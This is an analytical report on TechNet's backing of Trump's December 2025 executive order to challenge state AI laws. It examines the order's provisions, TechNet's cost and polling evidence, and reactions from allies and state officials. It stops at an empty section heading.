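# TechNet's support for Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

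## What did the executive order direct, and what did TechNet say about it?

TechNet is an American trade association that lobbies for technology companies in Washington and the state capitals. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", and TechNet welcomed it the same day. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court and to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. Two attempts to block such laws had already failed in Congress. TechNet wants a single federal standard for AI, and its president called the order "an important step" toward clear and consistent rules.

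### TechNet and its members

TechNet's *Our Story* describes the association as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives. Linda Moore, who earlier worked in the White House, in Congress and on five presidential campaigns, has been its president and CEO for 12 years. Her official biography, TechNet's *Linda Moore*, puts its membership at more than 100 companies with over five million employees.

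TechNet's members include several large AI developers. Kent Walker of Google and David Zapolsky of Amazon sit on its Executive Council, which Mamoon Hamid of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins has chaired since June 2026. Chris Lehane of OpenAI joined Walker and Zapolsky for the association's annual lobby day in March 2026, according to TechNet (2026). TechNet's *Member Announcements* also lists Anthropic, Scale AI and Cohere as having joined, and *As states take on AI, tech's top lobbyist fights back* (Albergotti, 2024) lists Apple as a member. Google, Amazon and OpenAI all build the kind of system that state AI laws regulate, and their ties to TechNet are the best documented because their executives lobbied with it in 2026, whereas the other companies could have left without any announcement.

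TechNet does much of its work in the states, and its regional directors cover the country from eight cities. Its *Benefits of Membership* reports that TechNet engaged on 808 bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. These are TechNet's own figures, and they cover data privacy, taxation, autonomous vehicles and other subjects besides AI. Still, an association this active in state capitals has a practical interest in whether AI rules are made there or in Washington.

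### Federal preemption, and why an order came at all

TechNet introduced its statement as a response to the president's order "on AI preemption". Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so courts apply a valid federal rule over a state rule that conflicts with it. Congress normally preempts state law by passing an act, but sometimes an agency does so using power that Congress gave it.

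The minimum wage is a simple example. Georgia's statute sets a minimum of $5.15 an hour, but most employers there must pay the federal minimum of $7.25. California's minimum is more than twice the federal one, and it is valid because Congress chose to let states go higher. Lawyers call this floor preemption, meaning that the federal minimum overrides weaker state laws but not stricter ones. If Congress had instead barred states from going above $7.25, federal law would override California's minimum too, which would be ceiling preemption. Much of the argument over a "national standard" for AI is about which kind Congress should choose.

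In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress replaced those laws with a federal rule. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were planning to try again through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which FedScoop described as must-pass legislation.

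On November 18, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "overregulation by the States" was threatening an economy driven by AI investment (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). He wanted a federal standard in the defense bill or another bill. The next day, his administration circulated a six-page draft order. Axios saw a copy, and its article *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) said that an order would have much less force than legislation and might run into legal trouble.

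The draft then seems to have gone on hold while lawmakers tried once more. *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2025) noted that proposals to preempt or suspend state AI laws had drawn criticism from both parties in Congress and from some governors. The defense-bill attempt failed in December, and Trump signed the order on December 11. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he argued at the ceremony that AI developers need "a central source of approval". The order does not create one, and it contains no federal license for AI models and no approval procedure.

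### What the order directs

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Bonner, Aqua and Tate (2025), in *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*, summarized this one for readers of the law firm HWG as a list of jobs for federal agencies. The order itself voids no state law, so companies bound by a state's AI statute before it was signed were still bound afterward. It started several processes that could later void a state law or persuade a state to stop enforcing one. None can do so unless a judge, a regulatory commission, Congress or a state that wants its grant money also acts.

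*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) opens with Trump's complaints about state laws. He argued that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also argued that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that he thought might force a model to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Finally, he objected that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

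Section 2 then makes it the policy of the United States to sustain the country's AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The rest of the order relies on this policy, directing officials to sue over state laws inconsistent with it, list state laws that conflict with it, and consider withholding grants on the basis of it. Because the policy names no particular duty or practice, officials have wide discretion to decide which laws conflict with it.

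Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge such laws in court. Trump suggested two specific grounds. The first is that a state law might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long read that grant as also limiting what states may do to such trade on their own. The second is that existing federal regulations might already preempt the state law. The task force can also challenge laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Attorney General can decide on that basis to sue, but a court must agree for the state law to be struck down.

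Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws that the Task Force should take up. The order doesn't define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also identify state laws that promote innovation. The Task Force can also challenge laws that aren't on the list.

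The list does, however, determine which states can receive some federal broadband money. Section 5 concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which provides $42.5 billion in federal grants for building high-speed internet networks. Some of that money, known as non-deployment funds, will be left over after states have paid for their networks, and the administration credits the savings to its own changes to the program. By the same March 11 deadline, the Commerce Department had to issue a notice making any state with a listed law ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The condition does not apply to the money for building the networks. The notice must also describe how differing state AI laws threaten to undermine the broadband program, so Trump decided the department's conclusion on that point before it had looked into the matter.

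The same section also covers grants outside broadband. Every federal agency must review its discretionary grants, which Congress largely leaves to the agency to award, and determine whether it may attach an AI condition to them. A state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already has one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The condition can also cover any law the Task Force has challenged in court, even if no judge has ruled yet. Trump set no deadline for this review, and he ordered agencies only to determine whether they may impose such conditions, not to impose them.

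Two provisions call on independent regulators. Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and other communications networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman must do so within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had published on its last permitted day, the FCC's deadline would have been June 9, 2026; a late list pushes the deadline back. The commission may also decide against any standard. This is the only provision in the order under which an agency might write a new federal rule for AI developers.

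Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, until March 11, 2026 to issue a policy statement. It rests on the theory that a state law requiring an AI model to give something other than its truthful output makes companies deceive their customers, which federal law forbids. Since a company could not comply with both laws, the federal one would prevail. Trump told the chairman to explain when this theory applies, not to assess whether it is correct. In a policy statement, an agency tells the public how it reads the law, but courts can read it differently.

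Section 8 directs two White House advisers, one responsible for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, to draft a legislative recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. It sets no deadline. The advisers must leave to the states child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' purchase and use of AI, and other topics still to be determined. These exemptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. Nothing in the earlier sections stops the Task Force from suing over a state child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous.

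Trump wanted the federal framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities, but the order left open what AI companies would have to do to meet any of these goals. He presented the order as a check on the worst state laws "until such a national standard exists". Section 9 requires agencies to carry out the order consistently with applicable law. Lawyers dispute how far a president can go without Congress.

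### What TechNet said

TechNet responded with a five-sentence statement from Moore. She cited AI's benefits, including medical breakthroughs, public safety and productivity, but complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements" that threatened America's ability to compete. She called Trump's order "an important step to ensuring there are clear and consistent rules" that keep Americans safe and let innovation thrive. States "will still play a vital role", she said, but a strong federal standard was essential. She also said the administration's efforts, "complemented by congressional action", were necessary for American leadership in AI.

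Moore misnamed the order, calling it "Eliminating State Law Obstructing National AI Policy". Trump signed it under the title "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which the Federal Register (2025) printed on December 16. Her version matches the title of the November draft, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", except that it has "Obstructing" in place of "Obstruction of". Axios and Hendrix both reported the draft title, and the copy of the leaked text in *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, has the same heading.

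Her phrase very probably goes back to the draft. News outlets had been printing the old title for three weeks, and the White House posted the signed order at a web address that kept the draft's wording. TechNet could have picked up the phrase from either place, so it doesn't show that TechNet had an advance copy, or that its staff wrote the statement before the signing and forgot to update it.

Moore repeated only one of Trump's complaints about state laws, that there are too many different requirements. She did not address his complaints about ideological bias or about state laws reaching beyond state borders. Her figure of 1,000 also counts introduced bills, which require nothing unless they become law, so they are not yet a maze of requirements.

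Moore's statement also leaves out how the order works, including the lawsuits, the list of onerous laws, the broadband money, the conditions on other grants, and the roles of the FCC and the FTC. She endorsed the order as a whole and expressed no reservations about any part of it, and short press statements leave things out, so the omissions shouldn't be read as disapproval. But a reader who knew the order only from TechNet would not learn that it directs federal lawyers to challenge state laws or that it puts states' funding at risk.

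A successful lawsuit under the order removes a state's rule without replacing it, and a state that agrees not to enforce its law in return for a grant ends up in the same position. Apart from a possible FCC disclosure standard, the order can only take rules away, so the "clear and consistent rules" it is said to be a step toward would have to come from Congress. Moore seems to have recognized this, since she also asked for congressional action when she praised the administration.

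It is much less clear what she wanted Congress to enact. She did not name any duty that a federal standard should place on AI developers, or indicate whether the standard should be a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, or a ceiling, which would override them. "States will still play a vital role" is consistent with either. At the lobby day three months later, according to TechNet, its executives spoke to House Republicans of a framework that includes preemption "while preserving a role for states in protecting consumers". This is slightly more specific, but almost any AI law could count as protecting consumers.

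Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, while Moore asked for a "strong" federal standard. Her five-sentence statement doesn't make clear whether she meant strong protection for the public, which would be in tension with the order's policy, or a standard strong enough to override the states, which would fit that policy well.

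## What was TechNet's case for one national standard, and does its evidence support it?

For more than five months before Trump signed the December order, TechNet had been asking Congress to restrain state AI laws. It argued that there were too many state bills, that complying with them would be costly and would hurt start-ups most, and that voters wanted one national policy. It also promised that states could still protect children and consumers. The evidence for these claims is uneven. States are passing more AI laws each year, but few of those laws regulate AI companies, and the cost estimates come from business groups that assumed much of what they were trying to show.

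### From a pause to preemption

On June 29, 2025, Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the proposed moratorium from ten years to five. They also agreed to exempt state laws that protect children online or people's names, images and likenesses, Axios reported. TechNet applauded the agreement, which Moore described as a pause on "state AI model development legislation" that would give Congress the chance to advance a national framework.

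The agreement lasted about two days. A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Axios reported quick objections to that condition. According to *US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025), Cruz told the Senate that the compromise had collapsed, and Blackburn then offered an amendment to strike the whole proposal. The Senate adopted this amendment by 99 votes to 1.

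In September, Cruz proposed a framework for AI legislation, which TechNet welcomed in general terms. Moore asked for standards that "remove barriers to innovation, and promote accountability and transparency", but did not mention preemption or the states.

TechNet's "Get the Facts" sheet was far more direct, asking for a "unified federal AI framework that includes carefully crafted preemption provisions" and rebutting five claims that it labeled fictions. The sheet is undated, but it cites a poll that ended on November 24, 2025, so TechNet probably published it while lawmakers were trying to put preemption into the defense bill. TechNet had praised a temporary pause in June, but it now wanted Congress to displace state law as part of a lasting federal scheme.

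### Would states keep their child-safety laws?

The first claim TechNet called a fiction was that preemption would stop states from protecting children and consumers. It answered that "well-structured" preemption would leave states free to enact and enforce child-safety, privacy and consumer-protection laws, and to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. It cited Cruz's September framework and the text of the June budget bill.

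The June text is weak support. Cruz's first Senate version applied to all state and local AI laws and dropped an earlier exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The later Cruz-Blackburn version did exempt child-safety laws, subject to the condition about burdens. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this condition would leave many such laws under the moratorium. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the compromise, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the moratorium had never covered "generally applicable" laws and that the new exemptions only made this clearer.

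Both readings can be right, because they concern different kinds of law. A general ban on fraud would have survived, because it applies to an AI company as it does to a car dealer. A child-safety law written specifically for chatbots that talk to children might not have survived, because its burden falls on AI systems and a court could have found that burden disproportionate. TechNet's assurance would hold for a bill that protected laws of this second kind, which the June bill did not clearly do.

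### How many state laws are there, and do they conflict?

Moore's figure of more than 1,000 state bills is accurate as a count of introductions. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data that the National Conference of State Legislatures had updated on July 10. S&P Global, citing the same conference as of the same date, gave about 1,370 bills and about 100 measures adopted or enacted. The totals evidently depend on what counts as an AI bill.

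What the enacted laws require matters more. In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for business clients, sorted 136 laws enacted by late November. Only 26 put specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others punish people who make or spread deepfakes, regulate the government's own use of AI, or set up study committees. Of the 26, MultiState classed 15 as narrow rules for businesses using AI in a particular field, such as health insurance or food delivery. The 26 laws come from 13 states, and California passed eight of them.

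Hayden (2026) found a similar result over a longer period in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that favors stronger protections for children. Of the 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden reviewed, only 33 contained rules specific to developers or deployers. Hayden saw a growing consensus in the laws about how to govern AI. Hayden did not reject a federal standard, and called preemption a normal part of American law.

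TechNet's complaint was that state requirements conflict. CCIA went further and predicted that each state might pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". Neither group named two enacted laws that a company could not obey at the same time. MultiState's list makes it possible to look for some:

- California and Maine both require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human when people might be misled. A company that labels its chatbot everywhere satisfies both.
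- Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to rely on AI alone when they deny care, and Texas forbids an automated system to make such a decision. An insurer that leaves denials to a person complies in all three states.
- Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer psychotherapy, and applies this to AI services on the internet. Utah permits mental health chatbots but restricts how their suppliers advertise and sell users' data. A company can obey both laws only by keeping its therapy chatbot out of Illinois.

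The therapy laws come closest to what TechNet described. They divide the market, though they don't contradict each other, since a company can withdraw from one state. A company can handle most of the other differences by following the stricter rule.

Business groups object to this. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the most restrictive state's rules. Some supporters of state regulation agree, and welcome it. Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that California "is the national standard" (quoted in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). One state's influence over the whole country seems a better argument for federal law than the number of bills. If California's legislature sets the rules for products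 sold in Ohio, people in Ohio have no vote on them. But that means one state has too much influence, which is nearly the opposite of having 50 different regimes.

TechNet could also fairly argue that the patchwork of state laws, though limited now, could grow. MultiState counted 99 state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 136 in 2025.

### What did the cost estimates measure?

TechNet supported its claim that a patchwork hurts small companies most by citing the Chamber's own analysis. Crenshaw and Richards started from SB24-205, a Colorado discrimination law covering AI that helps make important decisions, such as hiring. Trump would later criticize the law in his order. It had not yet taken effect, but the Common Sense Institute, a research group, had projected that Colorado would have 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030 because of it.

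The Chamber then used an economic model to apply Colorado's requirements to the whole country. It calculated that slower AI investment by small businesses could mean 92,000 fewer jobs. If productivity also fell by 1 percent nationwide, as the institute had projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

These figures estimate the cost of applying one strict law everywhere, not the cost of having different laws in different states. If Congress made Colorado's law the national standard, the Chamber's model would presumably give the same losses. The scenario was also unlikely in 2025. According to MultiState, no other state enacted a law of this type that year, and Colorado postponed its own until June 30, 2026.

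The Chamber's other evidence has similar limits. Its survey found that 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of differing state laws, up 14 points from 2024. As CIO Dive reported, the question covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI, and it measured worry, which may not match what businesses later spend. The Chamber also put annual compliance costs for a small business in California at nearly $16,000. That figure covers only California's rules, and it combines those on automated decisions with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements.

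It is still plausible that start-ups suffer more, because reading a statute and hiring a lawyer cost a five-person company about as much as they cost Google. S&P Global also cited experts who expected smaller firms to struggle. But legislators can exempt small firms, as California did in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Few start-ups come close to meeting either condition for the law's main duties, which apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a very high threshold of computing power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

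CCIA, a close ally of TechNet, put the largest dollar figure on the argument for preemption. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. TechNet did not cite this estimate in its sheet.

About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracting. Wagener took $1.3 trillion in expected spending on professional services and assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent. He multiplied that by a 15 percent productivity gain from AI to get a 3 percent saving. He offered no evidence for the 20 percent figure.

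The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate rests on a much stronger assumption. Penn Wharton had estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener used the Congressional Budget Office's ordinary forecast as GDP without preemption, added the full 1.5 percent to get GDP with preemption, and counted 17.3 percent of the difference as federal revenue. He therefore credited preemption with all of AI's expected contribution to the economy. Yet he also wrote that, without preemption, "most" of AI's domestic benefits would be delayed beyond the ten-year period, which implies that some would arrive within it. If state laws instead held back a tenth of AI's contribution, the same arithmetic would give about $56 billion.

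Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the benefit at no more than $269 billion. By November he had lowered his estimate of AI's productivity gain, which cut the projected contracting savings from $65 billion to $39 billion. But he had also switched to another growth forecast, which raised the projected tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. The total rose because of that new forecast, not because of anything states did in those six months.

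TechNet itself backed a calculation of this sort in September 2025, when it joined CCIA and three other groups in asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto AB 1064, a bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots. CCIA (2025), writing for all five, warned that in the worst case the bill could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax receipts. Those figures assume that the bill would deprive the state of the main economic benefits of AI. The groups' milder scenario, in which 2,000 AI jobs leave California, put the loss at about $44 million a year.

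There seems to be no independent estimate of what differing state AI laws cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted a year later that the $600 billion was still based on CCIA's own assumptions. Neither CCIA nor the Chamber subtracted anything for the harms that state laws might prevent, so their figures would omit that benefit even if they were otherwise sound.

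Two other claims in TechNet's sheet, about international competition and copyright, have even less support. The Chamber figures TechNet cited on competition do not compare the United States with any other country. TechNet also warned of 50 conflicting state approaches to copyright, but copyright is already mostly federal law, and none of the 26 laws on MultiState's list deals with it.

### Why did two polls in the same week disagree?

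TechNet's last piece of evidence was a poll of 1,978 registered voters that Morning Consult conducted for it on November 22–24, 2025. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) gives the full wording and results. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters on November 24–25, and its *National AI Toplines* (2025) seems to show the opposite, that most voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI.

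| Poll and choice offered | One national policy, or no state laws | State laws allowed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet: one national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| TechNet: the same choice, near the end of the poll | 75% | 25% | not offered |
| Demand Progress: should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress: a single standard, or a federal minimum that states may exceed | 34% | 53% | 13% |

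Most of the difference between the polls comes from the answers they offered. TechNet asked people to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", even if neither was exactly right. Someone who wants a federal minimum with stricter state laws on top could not say so, and might well choose the national policy because the alternative sounds like having no federal rules at all. Demand Progress offered the federal minimum as an option, and it was the most popular answer. Its question separated floor preemption from ceiling preemption, which TechNet's did not.

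Both results can therefore be accurate. If the two samples held the same opinions, the 34 percent who wanted a single standard and nothing more would count toward TechNet's 71 percent, and only a little over half of the other respondents would also have to prefer a national policy to 50 separate ones.

TechNet also left a "don't know" option out of the poll's main question, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. On the poll's agree-or-disagree questions, which did offer a no-opinion option, 14 to 22 percent usually chose it.

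The order of the questions probably mattered less. Before the first vote, TechNet's respondents heard about competition with China and the value of "clear rules" for American companies. Before the second, they heard that states had considered over 1,000 bills, then rated statements that nearly all favored a national standard. Only one question gave the case for the states, in a single sentence. The result changed by only four points between the two votes. In June, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had asked almost the same questions, and the result rose from 71 to 76 percent.

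Demand Progress's poll also primed its respondents. Before asking about a federal minimum, it asked whether they trusted technology companies to put safety first (70 percent did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy, and it described preemption several times as a Republican plan. Its 53 percent figure is therefore not a precise measure either, though its question comes closer to the choice Congress faces. Republicans in the sample preferred the single standard, by 46 percent to 38.

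TechNet overstated its poll results when it announced them. In its headline, it claimed that Americans "overwhelmingly" preferred Congress, and "not individual states", to lead on AI policy. But the poll question offered a choice of Congress, the president or "someone else", and did not mention states. Congress was chosen by 49 percent of respondents and the president by 17 percent. TechNet also reported that 68 percent of voters thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about *national* security standards, which few people would expect a state to set.

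The finding about Congress is also awkward for TechNet because, seventeen days after the poll ended, the group welcomed an order in which the president acted without Congress. Moore also asked for legislation, however.

### What role did TechNet support for the states?

Moore promised in December that states would "still play a vital role". TechNet's wording suggests that the federal government would govern how companies develop AI models, while states would govern harmful uses. TechNet has lobbied on state bills of both kinds.

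In Colorado, TechNet worked to change SB24-205, which covers businesses that develop or use AI. Ruthie Barko of TechNet testified in May 2024 in favor of amending the bill, while several other witnesses opposed it outright (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB24-205*, 2024). After the bill became law, TechNet (2024) told a state task force that it wanted narrower definitions, a chance for companies to fix violations before being penalized, and a delay. It called consumers' right to appeal AI decisions "untenable in its current form" and had asked for its removal. By December, TechNet and two Colorado business groups were proposing to turn that right into an opportunity to report concerns to the attorney general (Champoux, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, 2024). TechNet also asked Colorado to align its definitions with those of other states, which would reduce the patchwork without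 a federal law.

TechNet's part in New York is harder to establish. A different trade group, NetChoice, asked the governor to veto the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill the state legislature passed in 2025, partly because it would add to a "harmful patchwork" (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). That request is not evidence of what TechNet did there.

California offers the fullest test. Lima-Strong found that TechNet spent nearly $200,000 lobbying the legislature on AI and other technology bills in the first half of 2025. Its position on SB 53, the law about the most powerful models, was "oppose unless amended". Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the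 latest changes, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* still listed TechNet among the opponents when the governor signed the bill.

SB 53 concerns the development of AI models, so TechNet's opposition to it fits the division of labor. The state's two bills on companion chatbots fit less easily, because they deal with products that children use. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. TechNet signed the request for a veto and spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements against the bill. The five groups argued that the definition would cover nearly all chatbots, that the bill would violate teenagers' right to receive information, and that companies would have to check users' ages intrusively. Newsom vetoed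 the bill in October because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. TechNet commended him and said it shared the bill's goal.

These were serious objections, and a group can oppose a badly drafted bill without denying that states may legislate. But TechNet also opposed the milder alternative, SB 243, which requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial and to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Several industry groups accepted that bill after legislators weakened it. In a letter quoted in the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), TechNet conceded that SB 243 had "clearer rules" but complained that its definition of a companion chatbot was "still overbroad".

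Newsom signed SB 243 anyway. A few weeks later, TechNet assured the public that states could still enact child-safety laws of this kind. Under the Cruz-Blackburn agreement, which TechNet had applauded in June, California could have enforced SB 243 only if the law did not disproportionately burden AI systems.

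## Who agreed with TechNet, and who objected?

Business groups and several think tanks joined TechNet in welcoming the December order. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did consumer, civil-rights and AI safety groups. Most of TechNet's allies and many of the objectors said that a lasting national standard would have to come from Congress. The two sides disagreed about what the president could lawfully do to state laws in the meantime, and about who would protect the public if those laws no longer applied.

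### TechNet's allies

In her statement for TechNet, Moore said the administration's efforts, "complemented by congressional action", were necessary. That wording leaves open how much an order could do alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called more plainly for legislation. Jordan Crenshaw, co-author of its cost study, commended Trump but called it "essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent.

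Castro, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message on Fragmented State Laws*, called the order "prudent and justified" but conceded that executive action alone "cannot resolve the issue". He valued the order mainly as pressure on Congress, because it "raises the cost of federal inaction". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework* (2025) also put the responsibility on Congress. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did the same, writing that the order gave companies room to innovate "while Congress finishes the job", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

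INCOMPAS (2025), an association of communications and AI infrastructure companies, welcomed the order most warmly. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, called the signing "a defining moment" and mentioned Congress only as a partner in developing a "durable national framework". He described the order as following through on INCOMPAS's campaign to eliminate the patchwork of state laws, though the order does not eliminate any state law by itself. Pickering also praised the broadband funding condition, which Moore had not mentioned.

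The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, raised a complaint that Moore did not. Mahmood (2025), in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*, criticized state laws that "mandate ideological outcomes" in AI systems and read the order as a call for Congress to act. The institute was preparing its own proposals on children, workers, the role of states and transparency in AI development. The list is short, but TechNet offered less about what a federal law should contain.

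Although the Chamber called action by Congress essential, it did not think agencies should wait for it. In November 2025, both the Chamber and INCOMPAS had filed comments with the FCC that supported preempting state AI laws, according to the attorneys general who later responded to them.

### Objections from states in both parties

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected three days before the signing. *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (Northey and Clark, 2025) quotes his post, which said that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", although Congress could. He added that Congress had so far proposed no rules of its own and had only tried to impose a ten-year block on the states, which he called "an AI amnesty". DeSantis was promoting an AI bill of rights for Florida at the time, with protections against deepfakes and restrictions on children's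 use of AI. Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order* reports that, after reading the order, he argued that his plan was consistent with it and that Florida had a right to go ahead in any case.

On the day of the signing, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, also a Republican, asked for a different order "focused on human flourishing" and said that states must help protect children. He still held that position in February 2026. Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) describes him as accepting the logic of Trump's plan for American dominance in AI, but not if it means giving up state safety laws.

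Republican legislators in Utah were divided. Representative Doug Fiefia told KSL that he wanted a national framework, but one that Congress had debated (*Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). He objected that Trump was acting alone and putting state funding at risk without offering a federal standard in exchange. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore was less worried. He thought Trump was targeting states such as California and Colorado that regulate AI models themselves, and that Utah could keep regulating how businesses use AI with consumers (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). TechNet had suggested a similar division of labor. Cullimore still thought it "not proper" for any administration to use executive orders as legislation.

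California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, of "running a con". TechNet had commended Newsom in October for vetoing a chatbot bill. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) listed state laws that the office considered under threat, including those on advanced AI models, children's safety, deepfakes and AI-generated robocalls. The office of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued the Trump administration 49 times that year, but Bonta said it was too early to decide on a lawsuit over the order because "we don't sue until there's action that we can take".

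The National Conference of State Legislatures said in November that it "strongly opposes any effort" to override state AI laws, whether by executive action or legislation, according to Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025). Its position was further from TechNet's than that of DeSantis, who accepted that Congress could preempt state laws. After the signing, it took a softer line in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, issued with four other associations of state and local officials. The five associations asked Trump to reconsider and to set up a working group with the states to help build "a strong, unified framework".

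Attorneys general also objected jointly, more than once. On November 25, attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories urged congressional leaders to reject a moratorium. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, summarized their argument that AI creates new risks quickly and that broad preemption would stop states from responding. The 36 signers did not oppose federal regulation and asked Congress to develop it with the states. They were writing about the defense bill, sixteen days before Trump signed the order, so their letter is evidence of their views on preemption by Congress.

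In December, 23 attorneys general told the FCC that it had no power to preempt state AI laws. State of Arizona et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2025) is dated December 17. Bonta announced the filing on December 18, and Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule* gives December 19. According to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), only two of the signers were Republicans. The Republican attorneys general of Kansas, Mississippi, Ohio and several other states had signed the letter to Congress but did not join this filing.

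### Can a president override state law by order?

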